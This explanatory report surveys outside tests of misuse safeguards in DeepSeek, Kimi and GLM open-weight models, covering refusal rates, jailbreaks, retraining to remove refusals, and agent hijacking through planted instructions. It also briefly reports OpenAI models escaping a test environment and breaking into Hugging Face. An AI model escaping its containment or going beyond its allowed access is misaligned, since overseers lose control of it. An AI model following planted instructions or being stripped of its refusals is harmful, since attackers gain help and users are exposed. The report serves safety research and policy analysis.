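# Third-party evidence on misuse safeguards in DeepSeek and other Chinese open models

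## Chinese open models and the safeguards that outsiders test

A large language model is a program that writes text and computer code at a user's request and can operate other software for the user. Since January 2025, Chinese companies have released a series of powerful models that anyone can download. Developers in both China and the United States train their models to refuse requests that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. Government institutes, security firms, research groups and the American developer Anthropic have tested that training in the Chinese models, and have repeatedly obtained harmful help from them more easily than from the leading American models. How much this matters depends on what each tester measured and who was running the model.

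### The developers and their models

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became known worldwide in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Z.ai, also in Beijing, makes the GLM series. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Department of Commerce body that tests AI models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, publishes the Qwen family, whose downloads had risen 135% by September 2025, according to CAISI figures reported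 in MEXC's *US government report paints Chinese AI models a security risk*.

Outside testers have concentrated on these models:

| Model | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 |
| R1-0528 | DeepSeek | May 2025 |
| V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 (download from 27 July) |
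| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 (download from early November) |

R1-0528 is a revision of R1, and K3.1 Pro is K3 with a good deal more training. Moonshot offered both Kimi models through its own service before releasing their weights. K3's weights followed eleven days later (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Moonshot promised K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on the 5th. This kind of delay may improve safety. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends staged release because a developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still controls access.

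### What an open-weight release hands over

A model consists of its weights, which are its trained parameters, and a fairly short program for running them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone with enough hardware can download and run. The largest ones need a lot of hardware. According to Willison, the K3 files take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them in memory takes about a dozen of Nvidia's H200 chips. But cloud companies rent out such chips, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers.

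Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also points out. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so it can fix a flaw in the safeguards for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can release an improved version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open-weight models with spreading power more widely and making safety research easier.

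### One request in three settings

If someone asks one of these models to write ransomware for attacking a hospital, the safeguards in place depend on who is running the model.

On the developer's own service, the model may refuse, meaning that it declines to answer a request it was trained to treat as harmful. This is a model-level safeguard because the behaviour is in the weights, so every downloaded copy has it. The user may then try a jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing or framing input so that a model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. The developer can respond with system-level safeguards around the model, such as input and output filters, monitoring and account checks, and can close the account of a user who keeps trying. DeepSeek built a filter for R1 that compared each conversation with a list of keywords and passed any match to a second model, which decided whether to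 withdraw the answer. When DeepSeek attacked R1 with jailbreaks, it gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it.

Another company may host the same weights and sell access to them. Its copy includes the trained refusals but not the developer's filters or account checks. The host decides whether to filter our extortionist's requests, and can build a filter or use an existing one. Mistral, a French developer, offers a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A developer keeps some control over hosts through its licence. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that Moonshot's licence for K3 places commercial obligations on companies that sell the model as a service, but those obligations do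 not themselves screen requests.

A user who self-hosts a model runs downloaded weights on owned or rented machines, outside the developer's supervision. No filter runs unless the user installs one, and the developer has no account to close. The only safeguard left is the model's own refusals, and the user can try to alter the weights so that the model no longer refuses, which is called refusal removal.

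Safeguard test results can depend on how a model is hosted. CAISI downloaded the GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek weights, ran them on its own cloud servers, and warned that testing the developers' services or other hosts might give different results, especially on safeguards. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek also used locally run weights. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, the closed American models had their system-level safeguards switched on, as they are for the public, while the Chinese models had none, as they would if self-hosted. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker would face in practice, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the way the Chinese developers trained their models and how much from the missing system-level safeguards.

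### Four properties that pass for one

A model's "safety" covers at least four properties, and a model can have one of them without the others. Press reports, and some test reports, describe safety as a single quantity.

The simplest safeguard is refusing a direct request, one made without tricks. Many computer security tasks are the same for attackers and defenders, so CAISI explicitly included a harmful or unauthorised purpose in each of its 30 malicious cyber requests. A model could refuse all of them and still do the same work for someone who doesn't state the purpose.

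Resisting a jailbreak is harder, and the result depends on how much effort the attacker makes. Testers often use public jailbreaks, which shows what an attacker could do with little effort. An attacker willing to do more work designs a jailbreak for the particular model.

Resistance to refusal removal is a concern mainly for open models, because outsiders can get at their weights. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) raised this concern about GLM-5.2 within days of its release. Prompting a model does not measure this resistance. CAISI tested no altered copies and described its safeguard results as a lower bound because they cover only misuse through prompting. The Singapore Consensus holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must examine the harm it could do after malicious retraining.

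The last property is a lack of hazardous capability, meaning whatever a model could contribute to a serious attack if it did not refuse. A model without useful knowledge of pathogens does not need to refuse questions about them. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot tried to reduce K3.1 Pro's hazardous capability by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the older K3 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the gain from the new training, and the released model was still far better at this work than K3.

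Several official tests of Chinese models measure capability and have little or nothing to do with refusal. They include CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the assessment of Kimi K3's cyber skills that CAISI (2026) published in July with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In a separate comparison on 70 narrow cyber tasks, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. A high score on such a test does not mean that a safeguard failed. But if the owner of a self-hosted copy has removed its refusals, capability is the only one of the four properties that still limits the harm.

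### Misuse and hijacking

Testers also study agent hijacking, an attack in which the user is the victim rather than the attacker, as in the cases so far. Many people now run models as agents, which read mail, open files and carry out tasks by themselves. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how an outsider can plant instructions in an email, a file or a website that the agent will read while working. The agent can't reliably tell its owner's orders from other text it reads, so it may follow the planted instructions. In a typical test, the agent gets a legitimate task, encounters the hidden text while doing it, and counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

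Hijacking and misuse call for different remedies. People who self-host a model for office work want it to resist hijacking and will gladly add filters, but people who self-host it to write ransomware want it to comply and will add none. Evidence that a model is easy to hijack gives businesses a reason to be careful about using it, but is almost no help in judging whether the model would help build a weapon. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, reported the two as separate findings, though headlines about models that are "easier to hack" tend to merge them.

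### What a score counts

A misuse test usually begins with a list of harmful requests. The tester gives each one to the model, either plainly or inside a jailbreak, and a grader marks the replies by a fixed rule. CAISI uses another AI model as the grader. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the grader marks as answered.

Measured success rates also depend on how the test is designed. On a list of 30 requests, a single reply changes the rate by more than three percentage points. CAISI picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks separately for each model, which gives higher rates than using a single jailbreak chosen in advance. The attacker's effort can matter more than anything else. In CAISI's early hijacking experiments on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that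 testers developed against that particular model worked 81% of the time. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five hijacking tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every task had carried the same 57% chance on each independent try, 25 tries would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have been far more resistant than average.

Above all, a model that complies with a request may still give a vague or wrong answer. CAISI tried to catch vagueness by counting how many of the expected keywords each reply contained, and it found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed. Errors are harder to catch. CAISI states that its biology test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a fluent reply with a fatal mistake can score as well as a sound one. Software is easier to check because a tester can run it, and the exploit-building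 benchmark that CAISI used scores a model by what its code does. However, that benchmark measures capability, and CAISI ran it on the American models with their system-level safeguards turned off. Judging whether a model will give an attacker real help therefore requires both compliance and capability results.

### Uplift

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success from using a model, compared with using no AI model. Marginal uplift is the increase from one model, or one group of models, over the best alternative that would still be available. The set of alternatives is called the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the same reasoning to society as a whole, using the term "marginal risk", and adds that small increases can build up into a large one over time.

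Uplift and marginal uplift can differ. In a hypothetical case, an attacker has a 2% chance of success without AI, 5% with the best older open-weight model, and 6% with a new one. The new model's uplift is four percentage points, and its marginal uplift is one. If the older model had never been released and closed models reliably refused this attacker, the baseline would drop to 2% and the new model's marginal uplift would be four points. An attack success rate measures only how often a model complied, and a model can comply every time while adding nothing to what the attacker could already get elsewhere.

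## Three views of what weak safeguards mean

Few people in this debate deny that testers have got harmful answers out of Chinese models. They disagree about where the danger comes from and how much the models add to it. Some blame the Chinese developers for releasing capable models with few safeguards. Others blame downloadable weights from any country, because anyone with a copy can undo its safeguards. A third group thinks the models add little danger, since attackers already have similar tools. These positions overlap, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made remarks that fit all three.

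### Chinese developers as the source of the danger

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put this view to a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2025. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), he said that models that get better at science also get better at its dangerous parts, and that Anthropic has found that careful testing and controls can reduce this risk. He said that DeepSeek's models "exhibit the same risks, but without the interventions" that Anthropic and other companies apply. The main intervention he could see in Chinese models kept their answers in line with Communist Party doctrine. He also objected to the company's conduct, saying that DeepSeek, unlike every leading American developer, had published no policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous capabilities and add guardrails.

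The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. As models improve, they become able to give real help with serious attacks.
2. Chinese developers reach each level of capability some months after the leading American ones.
3. They release their models with much weaker safeguards, and American law can't make them do otherwise.
4. Dangerous capabilities will therefore reach the public unprotected, and the danger will grow as the models improve.

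In 2025 this was mostly a forecast. Clark put both versions of R1 about six months behind the American frontier. In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that a DeepSeek model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models give out hard-to-find information about biological weapons. He did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous" in this way, but he thought they might be later that year or the next.

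Adler (2025), who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, develops the forecast most fully in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*. He argued that developers catch up with each other quickly. OpenAI previewed o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek roughly matched it with R1 four months later. R1 posed little specific risk, because the skill DeepSeek had matched was a general one. But in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help fairly ordinary people make or obtain biological weapons and use them. Anthropic had no secret technique, Adler argued, so other developers would soon build models as capable, first a few and then many. Some would skip Anthropic's precautions, since no law required them, and before long anyone might be able to download such a model.

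Adler used DeepSeek as his example because anyone can download its models, nobody can enforce safety measures on the copies, and the company is outside US jurisdiction. Only the last reason relates to China, and Adler noted that other groups could build such a model too. He also considered the objections that Anthropic might have overestimated Opus 4, that few people want to hurt others with biological weapons, and that getting laboratory materials might be a bigger obstacle than getting knowledge. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic was mistaken, and he did not find that possibility comforting.

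Clark asked Congress for tighter chip export controls and more government testing, so that the United States would win the race to build powerful AI and do it safely. Adler rejected the race because reaching a dangerous capability first does not stop others from reaching it. He wanted legally required testing at home and agreements between the major powers.

By autumn 2026, holders of this view believed that the forecast had come true for hacking. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, working attacks on software by itself, and had given access only to selected defenders. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's newest model had strong abilities of the same kind, and that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". According to the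 report, this significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though defenders could use the model too.

Two House committees reached a similar conclusion in November. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity, citing a five-month gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. They compared the models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks, and argued that altered and renamed copies of a model would be far harder to trace. They also pointed to break-ins that autumn at several of South Korea's largest banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model.

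The US Commerce Department's view is more about customers than attackers. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation which found that DeepSeek's models performed worse, cost more to use and were less secure than American ones. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American AI dominated, that DeepSeek trailed far behind, and that this weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

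This is in tension with Clark's argument, which depends on Chinese models being close behind the frontier, because a model that is far behind can't help much with a serious attack. Lutnick's case is strongest if they are far behind. CAISI's language has become milder. In July 2026, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called that model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

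### Downloadable weights as the source of the danger

This view rests on fewer assumptions, none of them specific to China. Anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals, and the developer can't filter or recall the copy. The original refusals therefore give little protection against a determined attacker, and an open-weight model from California with strong refusals is about as dangerous as an equally capable one from Beijing with weaker ones.

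*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, applies this reasoning to all such models and adds that current rules are not equipped for the risk. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about his field of research at MIT, Casper said that users can undo any built-in safeguard "with enough work". As evidence that people do so, he pointed to some 7,000 models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing website, that their makers had deliberately retrained to have no safeguards. The best methods for hardening a finished model withstood a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, or a couple of hundred at most.

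Casper had more hope for leaving hazardous material out of the training data. In one experiment with biological material, this improved resistance to retraining about tenfold over earlier methods. Developers in any country can try it, and Moonshot later tried it with hacking material for K3.1 Pro. Casper also said it was hard to overstate how much good open releases do.

In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI reached a variant of this view after removing the safeguards from a smaller version of R1 and from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They concluded that the weakness was "not unique to R1". The three Western models were closed, but their developers let customers retrain them through an online service. The researchers' concern was therefore whether outsiders could retrain a model, not strictly whether they could download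 it. They wrote that a simple filter on the closed models' answers would have stopped the attack, but nobody can impose such a filter on a copy that someone has downloaded and runs themselves. They recommended that anyone assessing a retrainable model assume it will help with any request as well as it can.

### Little added danger

The argument from marginal risk goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. They proposed that analysts name a specific threat, then assess how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope with it, before asking what risk open models add. Analysts should also consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little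 evidence to say how much risk open models added.

Missing evidence is not evidence of a small risk. People who now say that the added risk is small rely on further premises:

1. Attackers can already use other open models, published knowledge and ordinary hacking tools.
2. Chinese models trail the best closed ones, so defenders can use the stronger models first.
3. A model helps with only some steps of an attack, and the other steps still take money, hardware or skill.
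4. A new Chinese model that complies with harmful requests therefore adds little to what attackers can do.

Nathan Lambert made this case in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He recalled two similar alarms about open models that had passed, one when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and one when it released GPT-4 in 2023. He called it a blessing that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's abilities.

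He also guessed that Mythos has roughly eight trillion parameters. Running a model that large, he estimated, would take about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, at something like $10,000 a day, so many fewer people could run it than could download it. He thought such a model would give the best attackers better tools without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

Lambert could then check this against GLM-5.3. More than a month after Z.ai released the model's weights, he wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He added that people who expected open models to cripple the internet had made a falsifiable prediction.

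A wave of critical software flaws, which some called "Black October", and more reports of break-ins followed soon afterwards. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim but said he was nervous about it. He discussed an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that let an attacker take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Lambert accepted that such an attack could have serious consequences, but said that finding the flaw was only one step and that a real attacker would still have to plant the page and carry out the rest of the attack.

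Some test results also support this view. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites the joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3. On 41 tasks, K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models with their safeguards off did so about 20 times on average. The article suggests that "the alarm may exceed the threat". However, K3 is older than GLM-5.3, and Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk.

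Another view focuses on the software under attack. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep advanced models away from bad actors may divert money and political attention from repairing vulnerable systems. It also warns that tight controls could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies.

Many companies defend open weights on broader grounds. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies had signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter Microsoft organised in July. The signatories say that relying only on closed models is "not inherently safe", since attackers can breach or misuse those too. In the text Microsoft published, they also list reducing risk among the possible benefits of open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)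 reported that Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined within days, while Anthropic had not signed.

### Where the positions overlap

In the ChinaTalk interview in which he criticised DeepSeek, Amodei said that a model's power mattered most and that the security difference between open and closed models was, for some purposes, "overblown". He did not want China to get a very powerful model, whether through theft or an open release, but a weak model did not concern him either way. He had said since 2023 that open-weight models were fine up to a certain scale. Lambert could accept most of this, but the two would disagree about where the limit lies.

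In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and Amodei responded in a statement on Anthropic's website. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for permanent military superiority or repression, a risk that didn't depend on whether anyone released the weights. His second fear included cyberattacks and biological attacks by people misusing AI. He thought open-weight models from any country were potentially riskier than closed ones in this respect, a view close to Casper's.

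Amodei opposed the ban because he thought bad actors were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and considered open models a public good if they lacked dangerous capabilities. He agreed with much of the industry letter but doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while the defence took years.

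Others also make concessions. Murphy and colleagues thought R1 somewhat less robust to jailbreaks than the Western models they tested, which supports Clark. They also called the evidence on actual harm mixed, because people have many ways of doing the same harm without AI. Lambert acknowledged that hacking might be a "red line" beyond which releasing a model's weights becomes morally grey.

Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, opposed a ban partly because of an incident that July. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, the models' guardrails hindered the work because the models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead and finished in hours what would usually take days. But Uren expected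 that someone would strip the safeguards from each powerful new open model so that people could misuse it.

### Four questions that divide them

Clark's argument depends on a large gap between the safeguards of Chinese and American models. It would be weaker if the gap turned out to be small, or if it disappeared when a skilled attacker tried hard. Casper's view depends much less on the size of the gap.

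People also disagree about whether the weakness is specific to Chinese developers. The relevant comparison is with American open-weight models, since comparisons with closed American models can't settle this. If the American open-weight models did just as badly, Clark could still object that DeepSeek had no published safety policy, and Adler that American law doesn't reach it, but neither could blame the weak refusals on the developer's location.

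Another question is whether a compliant model gives an attacker real help. Amodei thought in February 2025 that it did not yet help with biological weapons, while Fasano and colleagues thought in September 2026 that it did help with hacking. Both could be right, since an attacker can run software at once but needs materials and laboratory work to make a pathogen.

The last disagreement is about the baseline. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had already made offensive hacking abilities impossible to restrict. If the baseline includes all those models, one more release may add very little. But many of them are Chinese. Measuring what Chinese developers have added as a group means leaving their earlier models out of the baseline too, and the answer then depends on how good the best remaining open models are.

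## Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek on biological weapons questions

Amodei discussed these tests in the ChinaTalk interview in February 2025, four months before Clark gave Congress any figures. Asked whether he had a message for DeepSeek, he said its engineers seemed talented and should take the dangers of AI seriously. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" in Anthropic's test for hard-to-find information about biological weapons, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information.

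So "worst" referred to the model's refusals. Amodei immediately added that the models of the time were not yet dangerous. He did not say how many questions Anthropic had asked, how many the model had answered or whether the answers were right. He also did not name the model, though R1 had come out only weeks before.

In March, Anthropic (2025) wrote to the White House science office, which was collecting ideas for an AI action plan, that R1 had answered "most biological weaponization questions", even ones that made a malicious purpose clear. This was milder than the claim of "no blocks whatsoever", since it allowed for some refusals. Anthropic also wrote that DeepSeek "does not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities". Just before this, it had reported "concerning improvements" in the ability of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet to support parts of biological weapons development.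 R1 therefore rarely refused but was less capable than Claude. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) judged that no current model, including Claude, substantially raised the risk to national security.

### The 24 questions

Anthropic tested R1-0528, the May revision of R1, on 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization that specialists had rated "concerning". R1-0528 refused four of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Clark gave these first figures in an addendum to his June testimony and repeated them that September in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), his written answers to committee members. He did not name the two Claude models, but by June Anthropic had released only Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in that family.

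The percentages are rough because there were so few questions. The last column of the table below gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated by the Wilson method, which suits small samples. Each interval is the range of underlying refusal rates that are reasonably consistent with the result.

| Model | Refused | Refusal rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 4 of 24 | 17% | 7% to 36% |
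| Claude 4 model with more refusals | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Claude 4 model with fewer refusals | 12 of 24 | 50% | 31% to 69% |

The data favour a real difference between R1-0528 and both Claude models, although R1's interval slightly overlaps each of theirs. If we treat the results as separate samples, the gap is 37.5 percentage points for the first Claude model, with an interval from about 10 to 58, and 33 points for the second, with an interval from about 7 to 54. These intervals are too wide to give a precise estimate of the difference.

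Because the models apparently faced the same questions, a paired test would be better. It would count only the questions that one model refused and the other answered, and check whether one model refused more of them than chance would explain. Anthropic has not published the question-by-question results this requires, but the totals limit the possible answers. If the first Claude model refused all four of the questions that R1-0528 refused, then nine questions were refused only by Claude and none only by R1. A split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. If the two models had no refusals in common, the split was 13 to 4, and the figure rises to 4.9%. For the second Claude model, the same two extremes give 0.8% and 7.7%.

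These calculations treat the 24 questions as a random draw from a larger pool of dangerous questions, which they probably were not. They also leave out how a model's behaviour varies between attempts. Clark did not say how many times Anthropic had asked each question.

He also did not say whether R1-0528's 20 answers were accurate. He described no jailbreaks, and the result seems to cover only direct requests. In June he added that R1-0528 fell well below "the expected 50% refusal threshold" for such dangerous content. That is numerically true, since even the top of R1's interval is 36%. But he did not explain where the threshold came from, and one Claude model refused exactly 50% of the questions while the other exceeded the threshold by one question. He did not mention the threshold in his September answers.

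### Claude answered about half

Clark gave the September figures in reply to a question from Haley Stevens, a Democratic congresswoman from Michigan. She assumed that R1 would answer questions about biological weapons with minimal refusal, while "U.S. models like Claude consistently refuse those same requests". Clark did not correct her, but by his own figures the two Claude models had answered 11 and 12 of the 24 questions, and R1-0528 had answered nearly twice as many. That difference is considerable, but much smaller than Stevens implied, or than Clark implied elsewhere in the same document by stating that Chinese models "often lack basic safeguards".

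Anthropic also described R1 in stronger terms than its refusal count supported. In June, Clark called the R1 models "uninhibited", and in September he wrote that R1 had freely answered harmful questions about producing biological weapons. Anthropic had counted four refusals in 24, which is low but not zero. Those refusals do not show that Amodei was wrong in February, because he was talking about an earlier model, for which Anthropic never published a refusal count. DeepSeek may have added some refusals in the May revision.

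There may be a legitimate reason why Claude answered so many of the questions. The specialists rated the questions as concerning for their content, and Clark did not say whether each one also stated a harmful purpose. Vaccine researchers also ask about dangerous pathogens, and a developer whose model refuses all such questions loses them as users. Without seeing the questions, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Claude's answers were sensible help for scientists or failures of its safeguards.

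Anthropic may also have switched off part of Claude's protection. Clark did not state whether any system-level filters were running. Anthropic had such filters for a narrow class of dangerous biological content, but according to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published five days before Clark's written answers, it had so far applied them only to the Opus 4 family. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed Sonnet 4 among models with only baseline protections, mainly trained refusals. So Sonnet 4's result, whichever of the two it was, almost certainly reflects the model without such filters.

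Whether filters affected Opus 4's results is harder to judge. The public version had them, but a company can bypass filters when testing its own model, and Anthropic's internal traffic did not always pass through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that they did not run on any of the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The scores are weak evidence that filters did not affect the results, because if they had blocked Opus 4's answers and Anthropic had counted the blocks as refusals, Opus 4 would probably have beaten Sonnet 4 by more than one question. The filters may have been off, or most of the questions may have fallen outside the narrow class they blocked.

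If they were off, the test compared only the models' trained refusals and understated the protection on the public version of Opus 4. Clark also didn't say whether Anthropic ran R1-0528 itself or used DeepSeek's service, where DeepSeek can add filters.

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that many well-known jailbreaks get around the trained refusals of most current models unless filters also protect them. By that account, the 24 questions measured a safeguard that would slow down a casual user of either company's model but would not stop a persistent one.

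### How much R1 knew about biology

Anthropic also tested what the models could do. Clark reported total scores out of 100 on a set of evaluations about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens:

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | about 17 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | about 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | about 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | over 80 |

On most of Anthropic's other biodefence tests, R1-0528 did no better than a Claude model from October 2024. Summarizing the finding in September, Clark said the R1 models lacked capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". He still thought a model like R1-0528 could help an attacker with tasks that a well-protected model would refuse.

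In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 and the company's other models with baseline protections contributed little catastrophic risk, even if attackers had full access to them. R1-0528 scored about a quarter as high as Sonnet 4 on the pathogen evaluations. If Anthropic was right about Sonnet 4, R1's willingness to answer posed little danger in 2025, because the model had little dangerous information to provide.

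The one exception was the hardest questions in an evaluation about biological weaponization, where the R1 models and the Claude models all beat human experts, and R1 beat the newest Claude models. Clark called this interesting but did not explain it. Claude's refusals might have lowered its score. When Anthropic released Claude 4, it described using a variant without the usual refusals for part of a virology task that Sonnet 4 had declined to do. Clark did not say whether the comparison with R1 used a similar variant.

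Noisy grading is another possible explanation. The same Claude 4 document describes a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, written by staff with biosecurity experience at the consulting firm Deloitte. Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because outside experts marked the answers by hand. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat human experts on 17 of the questions, and two older Claude models each did so on 18. The 24 questions in Clark's test may have come from this set, but Anthropic has not said so.

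### Anthropic as tester and competitor

Few companies are better placed than Anthropic to run these tests. It had built its biology evaluations with Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and had tested people as well as models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, and found that only Anthropic had run a controlled trial of whether its model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. But Clark acknowledged that the federal government knows far more than Anthropic about national security.

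Anthropic also sells access to Claude, while DeepSeek gives away competing models. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* pointed out that neither American company had mentioned this threat to its business when it warned the White House about DeepSeek in March 2025. In the interview, the March submission, the testimony and the written answers, Anthropic's representatives described what R1 would answer and also called for tighter controls on the export of advanced chips to China.

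Chip controls have little connection to R1's safeguards. Stevens had asked Clark how Congress could require or encourage safety evaluations of foreign models. Clark first recommended keeping DeepSeek from getting the infrastructure it needed to overtake American developers, then strengthening CAISI's ability to test models. A shortage of chips would not have made R1 refuse more questions, and DeepSeek could probably have trained it to do so with the chips it already had. Amodei made a better argument in his July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, writing that chip controls indirectly reduce misuse by holding back the training of powerful models that American law can't reach. But that argument concerns capability, and Anthropic had found R1 well behind in that respect.

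None of this makes the count wrong. Clark published results that a company trying only to discredit a rival would have left out, including Claude's own answers to about half the questions and R1's better score on the hardest ones. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. In 2026 he opposed a ban on Chinese models, although he noted that it would have protected American companies from competition.

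The bigger problem is that Anthropic chose the questions and the models to compare, decided what counted as a refusal, and picked which results to release. It has good reasons for keeping the questions secret. Clark argued that developers can train their models to do well on public tests, and a public list of expert questions about biological weapons might itself be a hazard. But because the questions are secret, outsiders have to trust the result until someone independent runs a comparable test, as CAISI later did with GLM-5.2.

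### No published results for newer models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said they used the exchanges for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. It attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and over 3.4 million to Moonshot.

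Anthropic wrote that models trained on Claude's answers were "unlikely to retain" safeguards such as those against helping with biological weapons, but it gave no test results to support this. The prediction is plausible, since a developer that copies Claude's answers does not get the filters around Claude. The new model might still pick up some of Claude's trained refusals, depending on which answers the developer collected and how it used them. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot mainly sought to copy Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using software tools.

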